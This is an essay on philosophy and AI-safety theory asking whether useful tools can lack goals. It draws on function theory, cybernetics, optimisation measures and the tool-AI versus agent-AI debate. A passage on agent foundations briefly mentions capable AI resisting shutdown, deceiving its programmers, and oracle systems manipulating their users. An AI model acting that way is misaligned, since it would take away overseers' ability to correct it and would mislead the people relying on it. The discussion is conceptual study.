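# Whether a tool can lack goals while goal-directed agents use it

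## What is a non-consequentialist tool?

A non-consequentialist tool is a device that is useful to people pursuing goals, although nothing in its own operation depends on the effects its output will have. A pocket calculator is the standard example. A shopkeeper might use one to find the most profitable price for a lamp that costs her £8. She expects to sell 12 lamps a week at £15, so she multiplies 12 by 15 on the calculator and gets takings of £180, which leaves a profit of £84. At £18 she expects to sell only 9, which would bring in £162 and leave a profit of £90, so she prices the lamps at £18.

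She pressed every key because of the effect she expected on her profit. If she had cared about clearing the shelf instead, she would have settled on £15 or less. The calculator's circuits, by contrast, would have turned 12 × 15 into 180 even if the figure had led her into bankruptcy or a child had been playing with the buttons. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion thread, one commenter similarly wrote that a calculator returns 4 for 2 + 2 whether or not that answer will drive its user to suicide.

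When a person uses a calculator, only the person seems to have a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this is correct and, if it is, whether the same holds for chess programs, route planners, or a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can do.

### Consequentialist, goal-directed, tool

Agent foundations, the branch of AI safety theory that studies what agents are and how they reason, borrows the word "consequentialist" from ethics and gives it another meaning. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies on the basis of their predicted consequences. The shopkeeper reasons this way when she forecasts the outcome of each price, ranks the outcomes by profit, and chooses the price with the highest-ranked outcome. Because her forecasts are uncertain,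 a ranking alone is, strictly speaking, not enough, as the entry notes. She also needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, so that she can weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. She then picks the action *a* with the greatest expected utility, E[U(outcome) | *a*]. The calculator, by contrast, computes *f*(12, 15) = 180, and *f* has no term for anything that happens after the digits light up.

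Ethical consequentialism is a claim about what makes acts right. In its most prominent form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, it holds that the moral rightness of an act depends only on the consequences of that act or of something related to it, such as its motive. A person can hold this view without choosing actions by predicting their consequences, and vice versa. A burglar who works out which window will let him in unseen reasons from predicted consequences but needs no moral theory. A utilitarian may keep her promises and follow rules of thumb with hardly any calculation, because most ethical consequentialists, including Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, offer their principle as a criterion of right action and not as a procedure for making decisions. When applied to a system, "consequentialist" describes how the system arrives at its outputs and implies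 no praise or blame.

"Goal-directed" is a wider term. A system is goal-directed if it tends to bring about some outcome in varied circumstances by adapting its behaviour to them. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 essay, illustrates the idea with two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One uses minimax, which searches the possible continuations and chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program, which takes the rules as an input, still plays perfectly, but the table program keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone. By the essay's test, a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out which behaviour would best achieve that goal.

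The calculator fails this test for the goal of raising profit. If the price of lamps collapses, knowing what would help the shop doesn't help predict what the calculator will display for 12 × 15. One could still say that the calculator has the goal of displaying correct products. The essay aims to exclude goals of that sort, such as "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A", but acknowledges that it has no theory of how to do so.

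Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take this difficulty much further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward, and they point out that every system with outputs can pass for goal-directed under some description. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. They also cite a classical result about inferring a system's reward from its behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since all courses of action then tie for best. Behaviour alone therefore does not settle what goal a system has, or whether it has one. An observer needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones. A popular candidate, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask whether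 attributing a goal to the system helps to explain and predict it.

Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has or lacks agency only relative to a set of such commitments, which they call a reference frame, and they describe the choice of these commitments as arbitrary. The examples don't seem to support that description. Someone has to choose a principle, but some principles may still be better than others, and the paper leaves open which ways of choosing a frame are defensible. Still, anyone who says flatly that a calculator has no goals needs to explain which descriptions of it count.

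A tool is an artefact that an agent uses as a means to the agent's own ends. This definition concerns how the artefact is used and leaves open what goes on inside it. It also raises the question of where to draw the system boundary, that is, which parts count as the system whose goals are in question. Abel and colleagues recall Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong with the person, as part of what he acts and perceives with, or it may be another object in his surroundings. Likewise, the shopkeeper and her calculator together form a system that raises prices when demand rises and lowers them when demand falls, in pursuit of profit. The calculator alone is a system that turns keystrokes into digits. Both descriptions are true, and they don't conflict because they describe different systems.

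### Function, optimisation and optimising

Having a function, being optimised and being an optimiser are separate properties, though it is easy to assume that a thing with a function was made to be good at it, and that a thing made to be good at something is trying to do it. A thing has a function if it is for something, because of its design, its history or its use (philosophers disagree about which). An object is optimised if some process selected its form because it scores well on a criterion. An optimiser itself selects or steers towards what scores well, a rough definition that several authors have tried to make exact.

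A hammer is for driving nails, and it is an optimised object, since generations of toolmakers kept the weights and handles that worked and abandoned the others. But it does not adjust its path when the nail bends; it lands where the arm swings it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made this argument about a gun in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper on self-regulating machines, to refute the view that all machines are purposeful. They wrote that a person may use a gun for a definite purpose, but that attaining a goal is not intrinsic to the gun's performance, because the same gun will fire just as well at random. They also said that people design a clock with a purpose and that its movement is orderly, but that there is no final condition towards which the movement strives. An object can also have a function without being optimised. Someone who props a door open with the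 nearest stone gives the stone a function, though nobody shaped it.

A thermostat has a function, and engineers have optimised it, but it also steers. When its sensor reads 17° and the dial is set to 20°, it switches the heating on, and if somebody opens a window, the heating runs for longer. Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of an intrinsically purposeful machine was a target-seeking torpedo, which works by the same mechanism. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the machine does next. So by their standard, and by the definition above, a working thermostat is goal-directed. It is not consequentialist, because it only compares the present reading with the setting and forecasts nothing. The 1943 paper also allows for this difference. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, with no sign of prediction, whereas a cat runs towards where the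 mouse is going to be.

Arbital classes a chess program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist over a narrow domain, because it outputs moves based on their expected results, including the opponent's replies. Arbital contrasts this with human planning, in which a person can see that a good move wins a game, which wins a tournament, and that the prize money will rent a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. The engine forecasts only what happens on the board, so it will output the winning move even if its opponent tends to overturn the table when he loses.

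People are optimised in the sense that natural selection shaped them by keeping whatever reproduced. They also optimise, as the shopkeeper did when she compared £15 with £18. But she has no function, some religious views aside. Her job gives her a role, which she can resign. The hammer, by contrast, has a function but does not optimise.

Being designed to produce an effect is distinct from planning to produce it, but many arguments about machines move from one property to the other without notice. In Arbital's example, somebody selected an air conditioner from the space of possible designs because running it will produce cold air. The future cold air explains the machine's form, but the engineers were the ones who looked ahead to it, and nothing yet follows about what the machine does when it runs. The two properties may still be causally connected. Natural selection has no mind and no explicit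 model of the world, yet it produced animals that plan. Arbital raises the worry that optimising any sufficiently general machine hard enough would likewise embed consequentialist reasoning somewhere in it.

### The modest claim and the strong claim

The more modest of the two disputed claims is that some useful tools pursue no goals. One clear example is enough to establish this, and the calculator is supposed to be that example. Anyone who denies the claim must hold that the calculator does have a goal, because either its function or some description of its behaviour counts as one.

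The strong claim is that a tool could be non-consequentialist no matter how powerful it is. On this view, a system can be useful at any level of ability, whether in arithmetic, engineering or political strategy, without selecting its outputs by what they will bring about. Examples of calculators can't establish this, however many there are. To refute it, a critic needs to find only one kind of valuable work that nothing could do without aiming at results. The critic can still consistently accept the modest claim.

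The question became pressing in agent foundations because people feared what very capable machines might do. Arbital traces a family of dangerous strategies, including resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers, to some degree of consequentialism combined with a grasp of the relevant domain. If that is right, building a capable machine without goals is an attractive remedy. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, reported that newcomers kept reinventing this idea, usually as an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions and so, they supposed, needs no goals. *Neutral AI*, another LessWrong post, offered the program Cyc as a small existing example. Cyc does nothing until someone asks it a question, then runs its routines and stops. The post raised two separate questions, whether a useful AI could work this way and whether it would be much less dangerous. *Risks and mitigation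 strategies for Oracle AI* accepted that a confined question-answerer is safer than an unconfined general system, but warned that its users could still be manipulated by it or become dependent on it.

The best-known statement of the hope came from Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities; *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the notion of "tool AI" to a discussion he had published the year before. His model was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. He argued that an artificial general intelligence, a machine more capable than humans in all areas, could work the same way, with "no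 motivations" and no utility function driving it. In his scheme, agents and tools both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but an agent then executes the action, while a tool displays the result.

Karnofsky listed Rybka, a chess program, as an example of a tool. Such a program would also be a consequentialist in Arbital's sense, though only about chess. Both labels can be right, because "tool" describes what a person does with the program and "consequentialist" describes how the program finds its moves. But this overlap makes the strong claim vulnerable, because a tool in Karnofsky's sense may do a lot of searching for whatever leads to a specified result, and people who agree about every detail of such a program can still disagree about whether it has a goal.

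Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had replied to the oracle proposal that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, including which knowledge to acquire and how to choose among all the possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague and objected that it did not address the analogy to ordinary software, where powerful optimisation already runs in tool mode. Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo returned to the disagreement in a long debate in 2021. Arbital's *Implicit consequentialism* describes success for the tool side as a machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do. Such a machine would bring no new goals into the world, because all of its consequentialism would come from the user's thinking. The entry then raises the difficulty that the machine may be optimising internally.

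## Does having a purpose make an artefact goal-directed?

A calculator's purpose is to let people do sums. Its makers gave it keys and a display for that purpose, and if it shows 170 instead of 180 for 12 × 15, a buyer can return it as faulty. Someone who thinks calculators have goals could argue that, since the machine reliably does what its purpose requires, it seems to pursue that purpose. Whether this follows depends on how artefacts come to have purposes.

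### Aristotle's bed and Kant's watch

In Book II of the *Physics*, Aristotle contrasts things that exist by nature with the products of craft. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) each have a nature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Natural Philosophy* describes as "an inner principle of change and being at rest". A bed has no such principle of its own. If it falls from a balcony, it falls because of the heavy material in it, as a log would. Aristotle borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon, in which someone buries a bed and the rotting wood sends up a shoot. The shoot would grow into wood, not into a bed.

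Aristotle's point about the bed is that its order came from a carpenter. He remarks that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, nature would produce ships. The bed's inability to think is not the issue, since he also holds that spiders and swallows act for the sake of something without deliberating, and that plants grow leaves to shade their fruit.

Kant drew a related contrast in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). A thing has external purposiveness if it is useful to something else, as sand left by a retreating sea is useful to conifers. It has internal purposiveness if its parts produce and maintain one another, as when a tree grows leaves and the leaves keep the tree alive. One wheel of a watch drives another but does not make it, and a watch does not replace its lost parts or repair itself. Its cause is outside it, in a person who had the idea of a watch.

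The calculator belongs with the bed and the watch. By Kant's test, so does a thermostat, because it can't grow a new sensor. Aristotle's test is inconclusive for the thermostat, which switches on the heating in an empty house but owes its arrangement to an engineer. So neither contrast explains why a thermostat might have a goal that a calculator lacks. The contrasts do support the narrower conclusion that a thing can owe its purpose entirely to something outside it.

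### What a calculator is for

Modern theories of function are accounts of what makes it true that a heart is for pumping or a calculator for arithmetic. Larry Wright (1973), in *Functions*, proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The first condition separates functions from side effects. Hearts pump and thud, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. Likewise, calculators display the results of multiplication and give off heat, but shops stock them, and they have the circuits they have, because they display those results. Displaying the results is therefore their function.

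Neither condition in Wright's formula requires anything to aim at Z. In *Wright on Functions*, Christopher Boorse (1976) imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose of chlorine gas but passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. By Wright's formula, the leak has the function of releasing gas, which hardly anyone would accept. Boorse meant this as an objection to Wright's theory, but it also illustrates that something can meet both conditions without pursuing anything. Wright distinguished functions from goals, noting that goal-directedness is a feature of behaviour, whereas chairs and windpipes have functions but do not behave.

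Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function as whatever the part can do that helps explain what the containing system can do, regardless of why the part is there. One circuit in the calculator stores a number while another adds, and together these capacities explain how the machine multiplies. The calculator is itself part of a larger system, the shopkeeper's pricing routine, where its function is to supply the takings for each price. An object's function therefore depends on which system, and which of that system's abilities, somebody wants to explain. Even the thud of a heart has a function if the system is a clinic and the ability is diagnosis. The account doesn't require either the system or the part to have a goal.

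Ruth Millikan (1984), in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, defined a thing's function by its history. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and their performing it helps to explain why more copies were made. A factory keeps producing a model of calculator because earlier ones multiplied correctly and people bought them. A thing can therefore have a proper function that it never performs. The proper function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though most never do.

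Millikan added derived proper functions to cover novel items, which have no ancestors. Suppose a chameleon sits on a surface whose pattern no chameleon has met before. The pattern on its skin is new, but the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to whatever lies beneath, and the new pattern derives its function from the mechanism's. A one-off calculator prototype likewise derives its function from its engineer's intention.

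One could extend this to single calculations. The circuits have the function of lighting the segments that represent the product of the numbers entered, so once the shopkeeper has keyed in 12 × 15, the lit figure 180 has a derived function of its own. This is perhaps as close as a theory of function comes to giving the calculator a goal, because the right output now varies with the circumstances. But it provides only a standard for judging the output right or wrong, and does not show whether anything in the machine acts to meet that standard when something gets in the way.

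In *Technical Functions*, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (2010) began instead with what people do with artefacts. Their central notion is the use plan, a series of actions, some involving the artefact, by which a person can reach a goal. The plan for a calculator is to enter a number, press the multiplication key, enter another number, press the equals key and read the display. Designers work out such a plan, select or build an object that suits it, and communicate the plan to users. To ascribe a function to the object is to believe, on good grounds, that it has a certain capacity and that this capacity helps the plan succeed. The theory explicitly includes goals, but they belong to the people who carry out the plans.

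### Nagel's distinction

Ernest Nagel (1977), in *Teleology Revisited*, distinguished two kinds of purposive-sounding statement. Saying that a woodpecker pecks at bark in order to find larvae ascribes a goal, which is an outcome towards which a system directs its activity. Saying that the valves of the heart keep the blood flowing in one direction ascribes a function, which is an effect that a part or activity has within a system. The valves open and shut as the blood pushes them, and they would do so even if the result were harmful.

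Nagel thought that the two were connected, because in his view a statement about function presupposes that the containing system has a goal and that the part contributes to it. This may explain why the inference from purpose to pursuit is so tempting. If Nagel is right, the calculator's function does imply that there is a goal somewhere. But the goal belongs to the larger system, which here includes a shopkeeper who wants a profit. (Cummins would deny even this much, since his functions need only a system with some capacity that interests us.)

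Nagel gave two marks of a system that has a goal, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it changes, within limits, to make up for whatever might prevent the goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. If the animal drinks, the kidneys remove water from the blood faster, and if it sweats, the muscles release more water into it.

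The calculator does poorly on these criteria. There are many ways to get 180, such as 90 + 90 or 12 × 15, but the user chooses among them. If she means to enter 12 × 15 but presses 4 instead of 5, the calculator shows 168 and does nothing to reach 180.

The biologist Ernst Mayr offered a broader test in *Teleological and Teleonomic* (1974). He called a process goal-directed if a program controls it, and he defined a program as coded or prearranged information that leads a process towards a given end. His examples included a clock built to strike on the hour and, as the simplest case, the weight in a loaded die. A calculator, with its stored instructions for multiplication, would presumably qualify, but so would nearly every device that works as its builders arranged. If the calculator's "goal" amounts to the fact that somebody arranged it to give a certain result, attributing a goal to it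 only restates its function.

### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues used guns and clocks in a 1943 paper to argue that some machines have no purpose of their own. They wanted a test that would depend on a thing's behaviour and not on its history or uses. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast from tracking data where a plane would be when a shell reached it.

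They modelled purpose on voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass, they wrote, selects a purpose and does not command particular muscles to contract. The movements then follow automatically, guided by feedback about the remaining distance between hand and mouth. They supported the comparison between people and machines with a case where this control fails. If a light-seeking machine corrects its course too strongly, it overshoots, corrects again, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, have a similar problem when lifting a glass of water. Their hands swing increasingly from side to side, and the water spills.

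This account also solves an old problem in teleology, the study of the ends of things, which Christian Wolff named in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Explanations by purpose had seemed to require the future to act on the past. In a feedback system, the present error causes the behaviour, and the goal need never be reached.

Feedback devices are much older than the theory. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback that begins with water clocks, quotes a 1624 description of a furnace by Cornelis Drebbel that would keep its fire at any heat one wanted. The shopkeeper's calculator has no such feedback on its answers. If one segment of the display burns out, so that 180 looks like 160, the circuits go on exactly as before, because no signal returns to them from the display. If a radiator fails, by contrast, the room stays cold, the thermostat's reading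 stays low and the remaining radiators run for longer. The shopkeeper herself completes a feedback loop when she notices a wrong figure and presses the keys again.

Even a calculator may contain some feedback. A circuit that holds the supply voltage steady as the battery runs down works like a thermostat, and by the 1943 standard it has a goal. But that goal is to hold a certain voltage, which the circuit does whether the answers on the display are right or wrong.

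A better argument for the calculator can be drawn from the paper itself. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also describe purposeful behaviour that has no feedback while it is under way. Their example is a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that no new information can alter the movement. A calculation may be like that strike, since the display depends on the keys as the strike depends on where the frog is. But the snake's success depends on the frog as well as on its own movement, and if it misses it may well strike again. The calculator's supposed target is simply the output that its circuits produce for those keys, and any device can be said to have a goal in that empty sense.

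### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every step of the 1943 paper's argument. The paper defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor observed that, by this definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. The paper also described a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with some other object or event. Taylor complained that it never defined "correlation", and he took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a wind-up toy car that runs into a wall and stops would count as having reached a goal.

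The feedback requirement rules out the toy car, which gets no signal from the wall before it hits. It is less clear whether the requirement answers Taylor's deeper worry, that nobody can identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A homing torpedo might hit a ship, or run out of power and sink. We say that its goal is the ship, but perhaps only because we know what navies want. A defender of feedback can reply that the torpedo corrects its course towards the ship and not towards the seabed, so we can identify its goal from its error signal without appealing to what the navy wants.

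I think this answer works in that the mechanism does pick out a goal, though not quite the one the navy intended.

A torpedo that homes on engine noise turns towards a decoy that makes the same noise. Its function is to sink ships, but it steers towards the noise. A thermostat likewise steers towards a reading on its own sensor, so if someone puts a candle under the sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold.

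Taylor held that purposive behaviour involves a desire for some future state of affairs and a perhaps tacit belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. On this view, neither the thermostat nor the calculator has purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked whether the analysis of the car's behaviour changes in any important way if mechanical sensors and controls steer it instead of a human driver. They thought that if purpose is to be a scientific concept, observers must be able to recognise it in the act itself, whatever the actor is made of.

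The example works from the point of view of the man on the road, since he has the same reasons to jump aside in both cases. It does less to answer Taylor's point that people needn't watch their own behaviour to find out what they are aiming at. Feedback also has trouble with goals that don't exist. Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) describes a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals. Feedback therefore looks like a poor account of everything we call purpose, though it may be enough for the less demanding property of goal-directedness, which requires no desires or beliefs.

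### The marble in the bowl

It is disputed whether plastic and persistent behaviour is enough to make something goal-directed. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, from any direction and after almost any push. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent, but as Bedau points out, hardly anyone would say that the marble is trying to reach the bottom. The same is true of a pendulum that comes to rest.

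Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble because they counted only "active" behaviour as purposeful, meaning behaviour for which the object itself supplies the energy. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the bird uses the energy of the air, even though a soaring bird may well be heading for a particular place. Nagel tried other conditions. One of these requires the balance between disturbance and correction to depend on how the system is put together, and not on the laws of nature alone. A Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine by means of spinning arms, meets this condition because the spread of its arms is no longer related to the engine's speed once someone disconnects it from the engine. Bedau replies that the marble meets the condition too, since it stops returning to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl.

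Making a system more complex doesn't seem to make it goal-directed. Bedau hangs a pendulum from a balloon on a rubber band, gives it a steel bob and puts a magnet below. Each addition satisfies some proposed condition on the number or independence of the forces at work, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than before. Bedau concludes that these conditions leave out value. The woodpecker's search benefits the woodpecker and the governor benefits the engine's users, but the marble's return to the bottom need not benefit anyone.

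This proposal brings function and goal-directedness closer together than Nagel did. If people use the marble and bowl to test whether surfaces are stable, Bedau says, the device acquires a function and becomes part of a goal-directed system, although its dynamics have not changed. Likewise, the calculator is part of a goal-directed system when the shopkeeper uses it. But part of a goal-directed system need not be goal-directed itself, and Bedau claims only that value is at least part of what the bare marble lacks. The proposal also has difficulty with a thermostat that keeps a derelict house at 20°, which benefits nobody but responds to an open window exactly as it did when people lived there.

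The marble example casts doubt on whether plasticity and persistence are enough for goal-directedness, and so on whether thermostats qualify. It gives no reason to count the calculator as goal-directed, since the calculator has neither property with respect to correct answers or profit. We can therefore make the comparison with the calculator without settling what is wrong with the marble example.

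### Broken calculators, paperweights and stones

The theories of function disagree most about objects that have stopped working or that people put to new uses. Examples are the shopkeeper's calculator with a dead chip, a working calculator she uses as a paperweight, and a stone she uses to hammer in a nail.

| Theory | Calculator with a dead chip | Calculator as a paperweight | Found stone as a hammer |
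|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Still for arithmetic, if "X" means calculators of that kind | Gains a function, because it is on the pile to hold the papers down | Gains a function if she keeps it because it drives nails |
| Cummins | No longer has the function, because it has lost the capacity | Gains a function within the system of desk and papers | Gains a function within the system of person, stone and nail |
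| Millikan | Still for arithmetic, because of its ancestors | Still for arithmetic; any new function derives from her intention | Has no ancestors, so any function derives from her intention |
| Houkes and Vermaas | Still for arithmetic, as long as she has good grounds to think it works | Gains a function under a new use plan | Gains a function under a new use plan |

Function depends most on context in Cummins's theory, where choosing a different system is enough to change it. In Houkes and Vermaas's theory, function changes with the plan for using the artefact, and a user who works out a new plan does a designer's job. Wright's formula gives similar results if "there" can mean "on the pile of invoices". Function is hardest to change in Millikan's theory, because nothing the shopkeeper does today can alter why the factory copied earlier calculators.

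Where function does change with the user, it can't be sufficient for pursuing a goal. When the shopkeeper uses the calculator to hold down invoices, she gives it a new function, but nothing inside it changes. It doesn't press harder if a draught gets under the papers. She could also use it as a ruler or a doorstop without altering how it responds to anything. The stone, too, behaves just as it did before it became a hammer.

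An artefact can have a proper function, in Millikan's sense, without being goal-directed. A defender of the inference might appeal to proper functions because they don't come and go so easily, but the calculator with the dead chip keeps its proper function and does nothing. That is a strength of the theory, because it explains why we call the calculator broken and not just a plastic box. It also means that a proper function is a standard for the object to meet, and an object can be subject to a standard without doing anything to meet it. If the broken calculator still has the goal of multiplying, then chairs have goals too, and the word no longer helps anyone predict what a thing will do when circumstances change.

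An artefact's function can differ from its goal, even when its behaviour is plainly goal-directed. A thermostat whose sensor reads six degrees too low will hold a room at 26° when the dial is set to 20°. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating until the room is back at 26°. By any theory that allows for malfunction, its function is still to keep the room at 20°, but its behaviour is directed at 26°. Bedau treats such cases as a problem for accounts based on behaviour, since they give a faulty system the wrong goal. But the goal is wrong only in the sense that it differs from the thermostat's function, and an engineer predicting what the heating will do needs the 26° figure.

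A system could also steer without having a purpose. If lightning struck a scrapyard and fused a sensor, a switch and a heater into a working thermostat, it would have no designer, ancestors or user, and so no function according to Wright, Millikan, or Houkes and Vermaas. It would still warm the air around it whenever the temperature fell.

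## What separates an optimised object from an optimiser?

A hammer is an optimised object that optimises nothing. The thermostat that lightning made in the scrapyard is the reverse, since it steers the temperature although nobody selected its form. Most people would agree on which of the two is the optimiser, but researchers in agent foundations have found it hard to state the rule behind that judgement. Several of their attempts start from a thing's effects, and so from a measure of how much optimisation an outcome shows.

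### Scoring an outcome

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of counting those outcomes. One finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. The optimisation power, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimisation power of *x* = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as *x* ÷ all possible outcomes)

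Suppose someone wants ten coins on a table to show as many heads as possible. The coins can lie in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and only one is all heads, so reaching it scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If she gets nine heads, 11 arrangements are at least as good (the ten with a single tail, and all heads), so the score drops to about 6.5 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits.

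The score measures how surprising an outcome this good would be if nothing were optimising, so it depends on what one expected beforehand. If the coins are weighted to land heads nine times in ten, a toss of all ten gives all heads with a probability of about 0.35, so the same row of heads scores only 1.5 bits.

A high score also doesn't prove that an optimiser was at work. Ten fair coins will all land heads by luck once in 1,024 tosses, on average. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a fairly high score can even be evidence against the presence of an optimiser. If we knew that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would suggest that there was none, even though chance alone would score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

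We also have to find out what the preferences are. Any string of 30 coin tosses is the best possible outcome for somebody who wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky therefore added two conditions. First, saying what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the whole description of what happens, which it can't do if stating the goal takes as long as listing the tosses. Second, there must be no better description that leaves out optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. Talk of optimisation is useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome better than the steps that lead to it, as when a weak chess player knows that he will lose to a champion but not which moves will beat him.

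Yudkowsky's measure also applies to artefacts. He says we can call a Toyota Corolla an optimised object, even if we attach little value to the car itself, by scoring how well it serves the things we do value. A calculator also counts as optimised, because very few ways of wiring its parts together would produce a machine that multiplies. But the score measures the design, so it doesn't show whether the car, the driver or the engineers did the optimising, or how anyone found the design. Another commenter complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials, so a lucky first guess and a search through a million candidates can score the same.

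### The bottle cap and the liver

Under one type of definition, a system optimises for a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random instead. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, counted Yudkowsky's definition as one of this type and in 2018 offered two counterexamples to all such definitions.

The first, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. By the test of removal, the cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would probably evaporate or spill if the cap were missing or had a hole in it. Filan thought this was wrong, because the cap is a rigid object that some optimiser designed to keep the water in.

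He conceded that the cap does not meet Yudkowsky's full definition. "A rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap than any that mentions goals, so the condition about better descriptions rules the cap out. But he was uneasy about relying on that condition. A program might pursue a result badly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its source code, and he thought such a program should surely still count as an optimiser.

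His second counterexample is meant to avoid this reply, since nobody has a simple description of a liver. If Filan's liver vanished or behaved very differently, he would die, earn nothing and have much less in the bank. Given how the rest of his body works, it's hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. So the liver seems to be optimising his bank balance very effectively. Filan says it is more accurate to describe it as breaking down waste products, making proteins and producing chemicals for digestion. He later told a commenter that he did regard the liver as an optimiser, though not of income, since it keeps conditions in the body stable.

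The shopkeeper's calculator is in the same position as the liver. If she would set bad prices without it, the test of removal implies that the calculator optimises her profit. The test would imply the same of anything else she depends on, including her spectacles.

A commenter proposed repairing the definition by noting that both examples are products of real optimisers, namely the cap's designers and natural selection. On this proposal, a large effect on some quantity shows only that the thing is "downstream from an optimiser" of that quantity. This fits the cap well. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer of them without the crust, and his liver would be downstream from an optimiser of his income. The commenter added a requirement that the optimiser must come earlier in the chain of causes,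 which removes the crust because it is much older than hotels. The liver is a harder case, because evolution shaped it but was not selecting for income.

Other commenters tried to say what the liver lacks. One suggested that it affects income only through health, so we should describe it as optimising health. But health in turn affects digestion, work and money, so this approach needs a rule for where to stop. The same commenter noted that without a penalty for complicated goals, the best description of any object would be that it maximises exactly the physical effects it has. A simpler suggestion was that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and choose between them in a way that tends to improve it. The cap fails this test because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver does not optimise income by this standard, since it senses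 the blood but not the bank account. Nor does the calculator optimise profit, since it senses its keys and nothing about the shop.

### An optimiser that makes no difference

The cap and the liver have effects without optimising for them. Filan later argued, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that the test of removal also fails in the other direction. He adapted the kind of thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided otherwise. The chip never activates, and Alice seems responsible for the killing even though she could not have avoided it.

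In Filan's version, he is playing Go. He imagines what would follow from various moves and plays those that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan plays really badly, dies or vanishes. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win. According to the test, he is not optimising to win and might even be optimising to lose, which is absurd.

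A reply to the essay disputed the example. If Filan only wants his side to win, he fails to optimise for that by playing on instead of giving up his seat. If he wants to win by himself, removing him makes the outcome worse by his standards, and the test gives the right answer. This argument requires a limit on which goals can be attributed to a player, because otherwise any behaviour counts as perfect pursuit of the goal of behaving that way. The reply suggested admitting only simple goals.

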